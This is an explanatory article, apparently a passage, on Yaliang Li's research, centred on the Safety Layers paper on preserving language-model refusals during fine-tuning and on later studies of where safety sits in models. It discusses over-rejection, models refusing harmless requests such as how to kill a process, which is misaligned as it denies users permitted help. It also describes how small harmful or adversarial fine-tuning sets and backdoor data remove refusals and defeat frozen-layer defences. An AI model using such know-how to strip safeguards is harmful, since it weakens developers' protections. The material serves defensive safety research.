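# Yaliang Li's work on data quality and on keeping language models safe during fine-tuning

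## Yaliang Li's career and the safety problem in fine-tuning

Yaliang Li is a computer scientist at Tongyi Lab, an AI lab at the Chinese company Alibaba. He works on data for language models, ways to train finished models further, and software for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. His main work on AI safety is the paper *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which he and three co-authors posted in 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They report that a few middle layers of a model do the most to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and that freezing those layers during further training preserves most of the model's refusals.

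Li spent two years as a research engineer at Singapore Management University before starting a doctorate at the University at Buffalo, where Jing Gao supervised him from 2012 to 2017. He joined Baidu Research in California in January 2017, moved to Tencent America in March 2018, and has been at Alibaba since November 2018.

By early 2025, dblp's *Yaliang Li*, his page in a computer science bibliography, listed 131 conference papers and 35 journal articles. Nearly all are joint work, so judging his part in any one of them takes some care. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last has often supervised it. Safety Layers lists Shen Li, Liuyi Yao, Lan Zhang and Yaliang Li, in that order, and he is also the corresponding author, who handles readers' questions about the paper. On the large software projects Data-Juicer (which cleans training data), FederatedScope-LLM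 and AgentScope (which runs agents), his name comes third from the end, before Bolin Ding and Jingren Zhou. A larger Alibaba team built those tools, and he is one of its several senior members.

Several of his other papers deal with safety. Three from 2025 are about stopping image generators from producing sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures. One of these, *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, won the best student paper award at that year's Web Conference. *Exploiting Task-Level Vulnerabilities* (2025) presents a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and for defences against them. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) is about training a model on people's preferences between answers while protecting the privacy of the data. Before language models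 became the field's main focus, he studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records to steer a recommender system. Li's views on safety have to be inferred from papers like these, whose claims he shares with his coauthors.

### Truth discovery

Li's doctoral research was on truth discovery, which deals with a common database problem in which several sources give different values for the same fact and nobody knows beforehand which source to believe. A majority vote or an average treats all the sources as equally reliable. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) show why this is a weakness, using a table of politicians' birthplaces. Two of the three sources list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, so a majority vote picks Kenya. But the source that lists Hawaii matches the majority on Washington, Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, while each of the other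 two differs from the majority on at least one of those four. A method that gives the more reliable source more weight returns Hawaii.

The principle is circular because a source counts as reliable if its values are often true, and a value counts as true if reliable sources give it. Most methods therefore start by guessing the true values, then score the sources against that guess, recompute the values with the new scores, and repeat until the results settle.

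Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, made an optimisation problem of this. The two Lis are Qi Li and Yaliang Li, joint first authors. Write E_k for the total error of source k, meaning the summed distance between its values and the current estimates of the truth, and w_k for its weight. The method looks for the estimates and weights that make the sum of all w_k × E_k as small as possible, on the condition that the terms exp(−w_k) add up to 1. Without such a condition the problem has no solution, since one could push the sum down for ever by making the weights more and more negative. If the estimates stay fixed, the best weights are

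w_k = −log( E_k / (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_K) )

so a source's weight is minus the logarithm of its share of the total error. If the weights then stay fixed, and the data are numbers with squared error as the distance, the best new estimate is the weighted mean.

For example, three sources might give 10, 10 and 16 for the same quantity. The first guess is their unweighted mean, 12.

| Source | Value | Squared error | Share of total error | Weight |
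|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1/6 | 1.79 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 1/6 | 1.79 |
| C | 16 | 16 | 2/3 | 0.41 |

The weighted mean of the three values is now 10.6. After a second round, it is about 10.02, and source C has almost no influence.

With a single quantity, the rule just moves the estimate toward the two sources that agree. If 16 were the true value, the estimate would move away from it just as fast. The method needs the same sources to report on many facts, and the 2014 paper's contribution was a way to use different kinds of facts together. In its example, three databases list the city and height of five people, and two of them wrongly list Joe's city as New York. The cities alone barely distinguish the best database from the worst, but the worst also gives heights that are far off, which lowers its weight to 0.01. The best database has a weight of 0.67, more than the other two combined,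 so the method correctly places Joe in Washington.

Li and colleagues altered the rule slightly for their experiments on weather, stock and flight data. They divided each error by the largest error instead of the sum, which widens the gaps between sources, and they used weighted medians, which are less affected by a single outlier. They did not address sources that copy from one another, which is a limitation because agreement between copies is not evidence that a value is true.

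At Alibaba, Li worked on a different problem of scattered data, in which the owners cannot share their records with one another. *FederatedScope-LLM* (Kuang, Qian and colleagues, 2023), with Li as corresponding author, presents a software package that lets several owners fine-tune one language model without pooling their data. Each owner trains on its own machines and sends only changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Sending a full model of seven billion weights would take 28 gigabytes per round, so the package also offers methods that train and send only a small add-on. The package's tests measure coding, general language ability and school mathematics, but not whether the shared model still declines harmful requests.

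### What fine-tuning changes in a model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which revises every list using the tokens before it. The list that a layer produces for one position in the text is called a hidden vector. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden vectors holds 4,096 numbers.

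The model computes the next token from the final hidden vector at the last position. Research on refusals often looks at the last position of the prompt because any information the model has extracted from a request, including that it is harmful, has to reach that position before it can affect the first word of the answer.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer revises its input. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or to hold anything back. Alignment here means the further training that makes the model follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and they also have people compare answers and reward the model for the kind they prefer.

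Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-rejection. For example, a model asked "How to kill the process", a question about stopping a computer program, may decline because of the word "kill". Over-rejection complicates every measurement of safety, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests and be useless.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as answering customers or writing code. Each example consists of a request u and a target answer a, usually with a system prompt s, the developer's standing instructions. If θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

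−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer and the sum runs over all the examples. In plain terms, the model becomes more likely to answer as the dataset does. If the dataset has no harmful requests in it, no term in the sum concerns them, and nothing in the objective keeps the old refusals in place.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

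### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Safety degradation is the loss, after fine-tuning, of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They compiled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). Their main measure was the share of requests whose answers scored 5. This is a strict form of the harmful rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, because it excludes partly harmful answers.

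In a deliberate attack, fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Screening what customers upload might catch such data, but fine-tuning on everyday data also weakened safety. Alpaca is a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers that developers widely used for fine-tuning. One pass through it, at the officially recommended settings, raised the share of Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers that received the highest harmfulness score from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from 1 to 53 of 330 requests.

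Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may forget part of its alignment as new training overwrites old, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training only on helpful answers favors helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Their experiments do not establish which explanation is correct, but safety generally fell more with higher learning rates (larger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples. Mixing refusals into the training data helped, but the models remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

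The practical worry is that nobody will notice if fine-tuning makes a model less safe. A company that fine-tunes an aligned model to tutor schoolchildren will probably test whether it teaches well, but may assume that it still refuses the requests it refused before.

These figures are for models from 2023. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on two models from 2024 in *When Safety Routing Breaks* and found a much larger effect from much less data. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

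The two studies differ too much in method to show that newer models are more fragile. Guo and colleagues trained on their examples five times, at a higher learning rate than the one behind the 16.1% figure, and counted every unsafe answer, while the earlier study counted only the worst. Their training also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop large enough that a careful developer would reject the model. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Llama model, among others, and describes the loss of safety from ordinary harmless data as comparatively modest. It is well established that fine-tuning on such data makes models less safe, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the fine-tuning is done.

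The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA also makes a large difference. Using LoRA with the same 100 examples, Guo and colleagues measured unsafe answer rates of 2.4% for the Llama model and 4.5% for Qwen, slightly below where both had started. With 5,000 examples, the rates rose to 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. A small LoRA run may therefore do little harm to refusals, but keeping the original weights fixed does not guarantee safety with a larger dataset.

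## The Safety Layers paper: finding the layers and freezing them

One way to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning is to find the weights they depend on and leave those unchanged. In the first version of *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for those weights one layer at a time. They studied four small aligned models with public weights: Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat, Google's gemma-2b-it and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

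### Comparing requests layer by layer

A chat model receives each request inside a template, fixed text that marks where the request ends and the answer should begin. The last token of the prompt is therefore the same whatever the user asks, and it enters the first layer as the same vector, or list of numbers. Each layer then brings in information from earlier tokens, so any difference between two requests' hidden vectors at the last position must come from the requests themselves.

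Li and colleagues measured the difference as an angle. For two hidden vectors u and v,

cos(angle) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 and an angle of zero.

A large angle between a harmful request and a harmless one proves little by itself, because a question about bread and a question about tax also give different vectors. The method therefore needs a baseline. Li and colleagues took 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests and made 500 random draws. They compared ordinary requests with each other and with harmful ones, and at every layer they averaged

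angle(ordinary, harmful) − angle(ordinary, ordinary)

As an invented example, suppose two ordinary requests have a cosine of 0.9 at some layer, and an ordinary and a harmful request have a cosine of 0.8. The angles are about 26 and 37 degrees, so the gap is 11 degrees. If both cosines were 0.95 at an earlier layer, both angles would be about 18 degrees and the gap would be zero. The vectors at that layer would differ by subject, but a harmful request would be no further from an ordinary one than another ordinary request would be.

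In all four aligned models, a clear gap appears in the middle layers. The layers where the gap opens and grows are the first guess at the safety layers.

The gap alone can't show where the safety layers begin and end. Each layer passes on most of what it receives, so a difference that arises in layer 8 will still be there in layer 20, even if layer 20 has no part in recognising harm. A difference between vectors may also have no effect on the answer. To find out which layers matter for refusals, one has to change them and see how the model responds.

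### Finding the boundaries

Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a block of layers by a factor close to 1. A factor above 1 strengthens the block's contribution, and a factor below 1 weakens it. If the block drives refusals, strengthening it should make the model refuse more.

Counting the harmful questions a model still answers is a poor way to locate the safety layers, because aligned models answer so few that the count barely changes. Strengthening layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B left it answering nine harmful questions, and so did strengthening layers 7 to 12, which leaves it unclear whether layer 6 belongs in the block.

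Li and colleagues instead counted over-rejections. They compiled 721 harmless questions that sound dangerous, usually because of a verb like "kill". An aligned model refuses some of these and answers others, so the count can rise or fall with even small changes to the block.

The search starts from the block suggested by the angles. It keeps the lower boundary fixed and moves the upper one a layer at a time, counting refusals at each step. For example, if strengthening layers 6 to 11 produced 230 refusals, layers 6 to 12 produced 260, and layers 6 to 13 produced 240 (these numbers are invented), the upper boundary would be layer 12, the one with the most refusals. The same procedure, with the upper boundary fixed, gives the lower one.

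Safety Layers uses dilution to explain why strengthening an additional layer could reduce the number of refusals. If that layer has little to do with safety, the safety-related weights become a smaller share of all the weights that the factor has strengthened. This explanation fits the method, but a peak in the number of refusals doesn't prove it.

Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the final layer ranges. Dividing the number of layers in each range by the model's total gives the share that the method would freeze.

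| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Number frozen | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6 to 12 | 7 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6 to 14 | 9 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6 to 11 | 6 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11 to 15 | 5 | 16% |

The conference abstract of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* describes the safety layers as a small set of contiguous layers. The set is small in Phi-3-mini, but it makes up a third of the layers in gemma-2b-it. The ranges differ enough that a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model. The search takes little compute compared with training, since each candidate boundary only requires answers to the 721 questions.

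The scaling test is better evidence than the angles because it shows that changing the model changes its behaviour. But the search only considers one unbroken block of layers, so it could not have found safety-related layers scattered through the model or in two separate groups. The finding that the layers are contiguous is therefore partly a result of the search method.

The other weakness is that the paper uses over-rejection as its measure. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a process is reacting to the word "kill" and missing the meaning of the request. Layers that respond to alarming words would score well on this test whether or not they also detect harmful intent. The fine-tuning results matter partly because they use requests that really are harmful.

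### A three-stage account of the layers

Li and colleagues also propose that aligned models generally process a request in three stages: the early layers form a preliminary reading of the sentence, the safety layers detect harmful intent, and the later layers analyse the meaning more fully. Their evidence is that the pattern of attention scores changes around the same middle layers. These scores measure how much each layer draws on each earlier token when it revises the vector at the last position.

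This order would help to explain over-rejection. If a model classifies a request as dangerous or safe before processing its full meaning, it could easily refuse a harmless question that contains a violent verb. But attention scores measure only how much weight a layer places on a token. They don't measure what information the layer takes from the token or how later layers use that information, so the three stages are best treated as a hypothesis.

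### Freezing the layers during fine-tuning

Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT) is a small change to ordinary fine-tuning. It keeps the same objective and adds a condition on Δθ, the change in weights:

Δθ_l = 0 for every safety layer l

At each training step, the software calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. It then sets the change to zero for weights in the safety layers and updates the rest as usual. This takes somewhat less computing than full fine-tuning because the frozen layers need no updates.

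SPPFT freezes the weights of the safety layers, but their output can still change. In Llama-3-8B, the layers below layer 6 continue to train, so the frozen block may receive vectors unlike those it received before. The layers above layer 12 also train, and they could stop responding to the block's signal even if it is still correct. The design doesn't rule out either problem, so only experiments can show whether SPPFT preserves refusals.

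The August 2024 abstract mentions only ordinary data and harmless-looking backdoor data, which trains a model to behave differently when a particular cue appears. The conference version covers four kinds of fine-tuning data: ordinary data, two adversarial sets designed to weaken refusals without openly harmful content, and data containing harmful examples. After each run, Li and colleagues gave the model 520 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers. They recorded the harmful rate and the harmful score, a grade from 1 to 5.

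The table gives the average rise in the harmful rate across the four models, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 25.53 | 3.51 |
| One adversarial set | 58.03 | 2.84 |
| The other adversarial set | 57.93 | 4.42 |

After full fine-tuning on ordinary data, the models answered on average about 133 more of the 520 harmful requests. After SPPFT, they answered about 18 more. On the adversarial sets, the increase was about 300 with full fine-tuning, while with SPPFT it was 15 on one set and 23 on the other. SPPFT still weakened refusals a little, but much less than full fine-tuning did, and this difference is the best evidence in the paper that the chosen layers matter.

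Fine-tuning on harmful examples is a harder test, because every example trains the model to give the kind of answer it should refuse. According to Baek's summary, SPPFT again gave a much lower harmful rate than full fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later ran a harsher test, in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, and found that 100 harmful examples removed most refusals even with the published layers frozen.

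To test whether any freeze would help simply by leaving fewer weights for training to change, Li and colleagues also froze other groups of layers, but these did not preserve refusals in the same way. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports a similar result from an independent experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat. While training the model to handle images, freezing layers 6 to 14 cut the success rate of text attacks from 58.6% to 41.3%, but freezing layers 0 to 5 or 15 to 31 gave rates above 60%.

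Li and colleagues also compared their method with one that freezes individual neurons, the small computing units inside a layer. Earlier research had identified neurons scattered through the model as important for safety, but freezing only those did not prevent the loss of refusals. This may be because fine-tuning can still change the surrounding neurons in ways that cancel out the frozen neurons' contribution. Freezing a whole layer leaves no neurons within it that can change in this way, although the layers above and below still can.

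Li and colleagues checked whether freezing the safety layers stopped the model from learning its new task. They used Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer reappears in the model's answer in the same order, and the knowledge test MMLU. Models trained with SPPFT performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones. Rouge-L is a rough measure, since a correct answer in different words scores badly, but it should reveal whether a model has failed to pick up the style and content of its training data.

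Also, not every developer uses full fine-tuning. In tests by Guo and colleagues, using LoRA on small, harmless datasets did little damage to refusals, so developers who already do this may have less to gain from SPPFT than the table suggests.

### Whether alignment creates the layers

Li and colleagues compared the angles in the same way for base models, which have not been through alignment. They could do this for only three of their four models, because Microsoft had not released a base version of Phi-3-mini. The gap was missing in all three base models, so they concluded that alignment produces the safety layers.

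The missing gap shows that alignment changes how these models represent harmful requests. It doesn't rule out that base models can already tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, and several other studies indicate that they can.

Two months before the Safety Layers paper appeared, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) tested this using the same last-position vectors. Even weak classifiers, trained at every layer of base and chat models, could recognise harmful inputs from the early layers onward. The paper concluded that models learn ethical concepts from the text they first train on, before alignment.

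Lee and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on three base models and their aligned versions. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, so that the two groups would be similar in style, and gave each base model the same tokens as its aligned version, including the chat template. They trained a classifier on the last-position vectors at four depths and measured the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

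The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and the aligned models scored 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, with no language model, scored 0.834 to 0.846. Vocabulary therefore accounts for much of the separation, but the base models clearly hold information beyond it. Alignment raised the score at every depth tested, though only by 0.026 to 0.043.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides weaker support, as it covers moral categories in general and not harmful requests. All seven base models in the study represented five moral categories in separable ways, and further training changed this existing structure selectively. The threshold for counting a category as separable was only 0.55, on a scale where chance is 0.5, so this is not evidence that base models make sharp moral distinctions.

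These findings are compatible with the missing gap, because an angle depends on all the numbers in the vector, while a classifier can use one direction and ignore the rest. As an invented example, suppose the vectors for two ordinary requests are 26 degrees apart because of many small differences spread evenly over 4,096 numbers. Suppose also that harmful requests all shift the vector in one further direction, by a tenth of the length of the part that all the vectors share. The average angle between an ordinary and a harmful request would grow by only half a degree, which would be hard to see on a graph. But the shift would be about 19 times the normal variation between requests along that direction, so a classifier using it would make almost no mistakes.

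On a more cautious reading, alignment gives much more influence to a distinction the model can already make. The difference becomes large enough to dominate the comparison of angles, and the model learns to refuse when it is present. The name "safety layers" still suits the layers where this happens. But recognising harm and acting on it are separate abilities, so a model could lose its refusals in fine-tuning while still representing harmful requests as different.

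### Conditions and limits of the defence

SPPFT only works if whoever trains the model chooses to use it. A business that fine-tunes a model for its own customers has good reason to, since it loses little and protects against accidental loss of the model's refusals. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can freeze the safety layers on its own machines, whatever data its customers upload. But SPPFT can't stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights from training every layer.

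Baek points out that the paper tests only a few models and that its over-rejection dataset is small and proprietary. The largest of the four models has about eight billion weights. Larger models have more layers, and these experiments can't establish whether they contain the same kind of compact block.

Baek also criticizes the paper for not testing against strong and varied jailbreaks. The 520 requests test whether a fine-tuned model still refuses direct requests for harmful help. A model could pass that test and still comply with a request that disguises its purpose, and fine-tuning might weaken its resistance to disguised requests before its resistance to direct ones.

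## Later evidence on where safety lies and how to keep it

The Safety Layers paper places the recognition of harmful requests in a block of middle layers. Other groups have searched some of the same models and found different locations. The paper acknowledges that Wei Zhao and colleagues, in 2024 work on editing particular layers, also described safety layers but found them in a completely different range for Llama-2. The disagreement matters in practice because protecting one part of a model works only if fine-tuning can't remove refusals by changing another part.

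### Searches for individual neurons

A different team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for much smaller units than layers. They define a neuron as a single row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. For each neuron and each harmful request x, they measured

‖ h_without(x) − h(x) ‖

where h(x) is the layer's normal output, h_without(x) is its output with the neuron set to zero, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if this length reaches a fixed threshold for every harmful request in the collection.

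Safety neurons make up less than 1% of the weights. Setting about 0.5% of the neurons to zero raised the average harmful rate of Llama-2-7b-chat from 4.2% to 87.2%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. The model's average score on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell slightly, from 36.5 to 34.8. These tests were necessary because the search for safety neurons used only harmful requests, so it could have picked out neurons that the model needs for every request.

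In Llama-2, 77% of the safety neurons are in the attention part of the layers, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers removed nearly all refusals, and in Llama-3-8B it took the first sixteen. When Zhao and colleagues started from the last layer and worked backwards, refusals broke down only once nearly all the safety neurons were off. They conclude that the first several layers handle safety together. But *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) cites earlier research that puts the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B mainly in deeper layers.

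Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, also found a small set of neurons that safety depends on. They hypothesize that safety alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple task should need only a small part of the model. To find that part, they removed different groups of neurons and compared the effects on refusals and on ordinary abilities. Removing 1.4% of the units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 15.5% to 86.5%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. They also report that freezing 7.5% of the units during fine-tuning preserved safety. In the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version, they still conclude that safety works at the level of neurons.

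### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Yaliang Li and his co-authors made whole blocks of layers slightly stronger or weaker and counted refusals of harmless questions, whereas the neuron studies removed units completely and counted answers to harmful questions.

Removing a unit can show that refusals depend on it, but not that it detects harm. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 passes on the information that a request mentions a weapon, and layers 8 to 10 use this to judge the request. Zeroing that neuron would stop the refusal as surely as damaging layer 9 would. Removal tests therefore tend to single out early layers, because all the later ones depend on them. Strengthening the same neuron by a few percent might change very little, so a scaling test could still single out the middle layers.

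The findings also overlap more than they first appear to. The first ten layers of Llama-2 include part of the published block, layers 6 to 14, and a small number of neurons could account for most of a block's effect on safety. Each search could also return only the kind of component it looked for, whether a block of layers or a set of neurons.

Lee and colleagues used a third method to locate the damage from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples until the refusals disappeared. Then they replaced the damaged model's hidden vectors at one layer with the original model's, both for the prompt and for each new token of the answer. If refusals return, the layers above can still produce them when they receive the right input. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest layer at which refusals returned was about layer 12 after training on five harmful examples and, on average, layer 17 after training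 on 100. Across six models trained on 100 examples, this layer ranged from 47% to 81% of the way up the model. The location therefore depends on both the model and the amount of fine-tuning.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own directions of weight change. If a model's weights are treated as one long list of numbers, any training run moves that list in some direction. They compared the changes from alignment, training on mathematics and training on harmful answers in five Llama and Qwen models. If safety had its own directions, training on harmful answers should mostly reverse alignment's changes.

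Their strongest result is that the main directions of harmful training overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of alignment. No single layer cleanly separated safety from general learning.

They also tried to filter the harm out of fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful. On Qwen-2.5-3B, unfiltered training raised accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 73% and the harmful score from 1.47 to 1.99. With a filter based on half of the alignment directions, accuracy was 65% and the harmful score was 1.69. A filter based on random directions did about as well, with 64% and 1.57. The filters reduced harm by undoing some of the training in general, including much of the useful learning.

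This is compatible with the neuron results, because a model can depend heavily on a few units that also do other work. It is also compatible with SPPFT having some success, since freezing a layer prevents it from changing in any direction. But it is no reason to expect the remaining layers to be irrelevant to safety.

### Independent tests of the frozen layers

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of SPPFT. They took the four models from the Safety Layers paper, froze the published layers, and fully fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. As a control, they froze a block of equally many layers higher in each model. The table gives the range of refusal rates over three runs.

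| Model | Before training | Nothing frozen | Published layers frozen | Higher block frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published layers preserved almost none of the refusals, and on Llama-2 it did no better than the control. Only gemma-2b-it showed a visible gain, and the control still did better in one of the three runs. The refusal rates count only answers that contain a recognisable refusal, but a separate safety classifier gave similar results. With the published layers frozen, it rated as unsafe 90% to 99% of the Llama-3 model's answers and 66% to 80% of gemma's.

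These results are much worse than the original ones. Lee and colleagues describe the original evaluation as covering only ordinary and backdoor data, but the conference version also includes harmful examples, on which SPPFT did far better than full fine-tuning. Differences in the data, the strength of the training or the scoring could explain the gap. The test shows that SPPFT's protection can fail completely when someone sets out to remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't overturn the finding that SPPFT protects them when the data is ordinary.

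Further experiments suggest why. The team froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, more than half the model, and repeated the training. Refusals still disappeared, but the damage had moved to higher layers. Restoring the original hidden vectors now brought refusals back only from layer 27 or 28, compared with layer 15 when nothing was frozen. The upper layers had changed so that they no longer turned the intact signal from the frozen layers into a refusal.

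Changing the lowest layers can also damage a model's safety. When fine-tuning could change only the lowest four layers, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32% on all six models in this part of the study. SPPFT does not freeze those layers.

Freezing worked much better when there was little harmful data. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests after training on five harmful examples. Without freezing, it refused at most 5%. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25 examples.

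A more realistic test used 100 examples, most of them from an ordinary task. The model learned the task in every case, but the effect of the freeze depended on the share of harmful data:

| Harmful share of the data | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, layers 0 to 17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

A company whose customer data accidentally contains a few harmful examples could therefore benefit from freezing layers. These runs used LoRA and froze 18 layers. SPPFT freezes seven in the similar Llama-3-8B, so the runs don't show that freezing this narrower block would protect the model as well.

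### Limiting the direction of change

Other defences let every layer train but restrict how the weights may change. One is *AsFT* (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). It starts from the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base model, which they call the alignment direction. They found that the weights can move some distance in this direction while the model stays safe, but small movements in harmful directions quickly weaken refusals. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin.

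The method divides each change in the weights, ΔW, into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder, C ΔW. Training then minimises

task error + λ ‖C ΔW‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still change in other directions, but only if the improvement on the task outweighs the cost.

In the team's main test, Llama-2-7b-chat learned to sort news articles by topic from datasets in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. On average, AsFT cut the harmful rate from 21.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. As evidence for the method, the team found that harmful training moves the weights almost at right angles to the alignment direction. This is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space with millions of dimensions are close to a right angle. Useful training may well move the weights at nearly right angles to the alignment direction too,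 in which case the penalty would hold back learning in general.

Results from another group are consistent with that worry. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned several models on school mathematics and compared AsFT with other defences, including their own, WSR-Tune. Each cell below shows the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by accuracy in mathematics, both in percent.

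| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 5.4 / 69.8 | 3.6 / 67.3 |
| AsFT | 5.3 / 19.7 | 4.8 / 36.6 | 3.7 / 71.6 |
| RSN-Tune | 20.7 / 40.3 | 41.2 / 71.6 | 38.3 / 71.3 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 5.0 / 70.8 | 2.7 / 70.8 |

AsFT made Llama-2 much safer but halved its accuracy. It reduced Gemma's accuracy nearly as much with almost no gain in safety, while it improved Qwen's performance on the task and left its safety about the same. Mathematics probably requires larger changes to the weights than sorting news, so a penalty that does no harm when a model learns to sort news can lower its accuracy in mathematics.

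Zhao and colleagues built a defence called RSN-Tune on their safety neurons. It first strengthens the safety neurons that the model doesn't also need for general abilities, so that later training is less likely to disturb them. In their test, it reduced Llama-2's harmful rate after mathematics training from 41% to 26%. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it gave no protection on Llama-2 and left the other two models far less safe than plain fine-tuning did. It is unclear why protecting neurons would make a model so much less safe, and part of the difference may come from the settings, since Kim's team chose a separate learning rate for each method. Still, the result agrees with the Safety Layers experiments, in which freezing scattered neurons also failed.

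WSR-Tune also freezes weights, but it first rewrites them in a different coordinate system. The team records the hidden vectors that a model produces on harmful requests paired with refusals, and finds the directions in which those vectors vary most. They then express the weights in terms of those directions and freeze the 10% that most affect the model's refusals. Each frozen number represents a pattern across many of the original weights.

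A preliminary experiment shows why this might help. After ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, 53.8% of attacks succeeded. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered this to 34.0%, and freezing half lowered it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune lowered it to 14.7% with only 10% frozen. Safety in this model seems to depend on many weights together, which makes it hard to protect by choosing individual weights to freeze. However, the comparison comes from the method's own developers and doesn't include SPPFT.

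Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) corrects each training step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied gradients, the lists of numbers that indicate how the error would change with each weight. They found that safety gradients lie in a few directions, while gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many, and that the two often conflict. SPF removes only the conflicting part of the task gradient.

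With a single safety direction s of length 1, the idea comes down to a short rule. If g is the task gradient and g · s is negative, a normal training step would make the model less safe, so the step uses

g − (g · s) s

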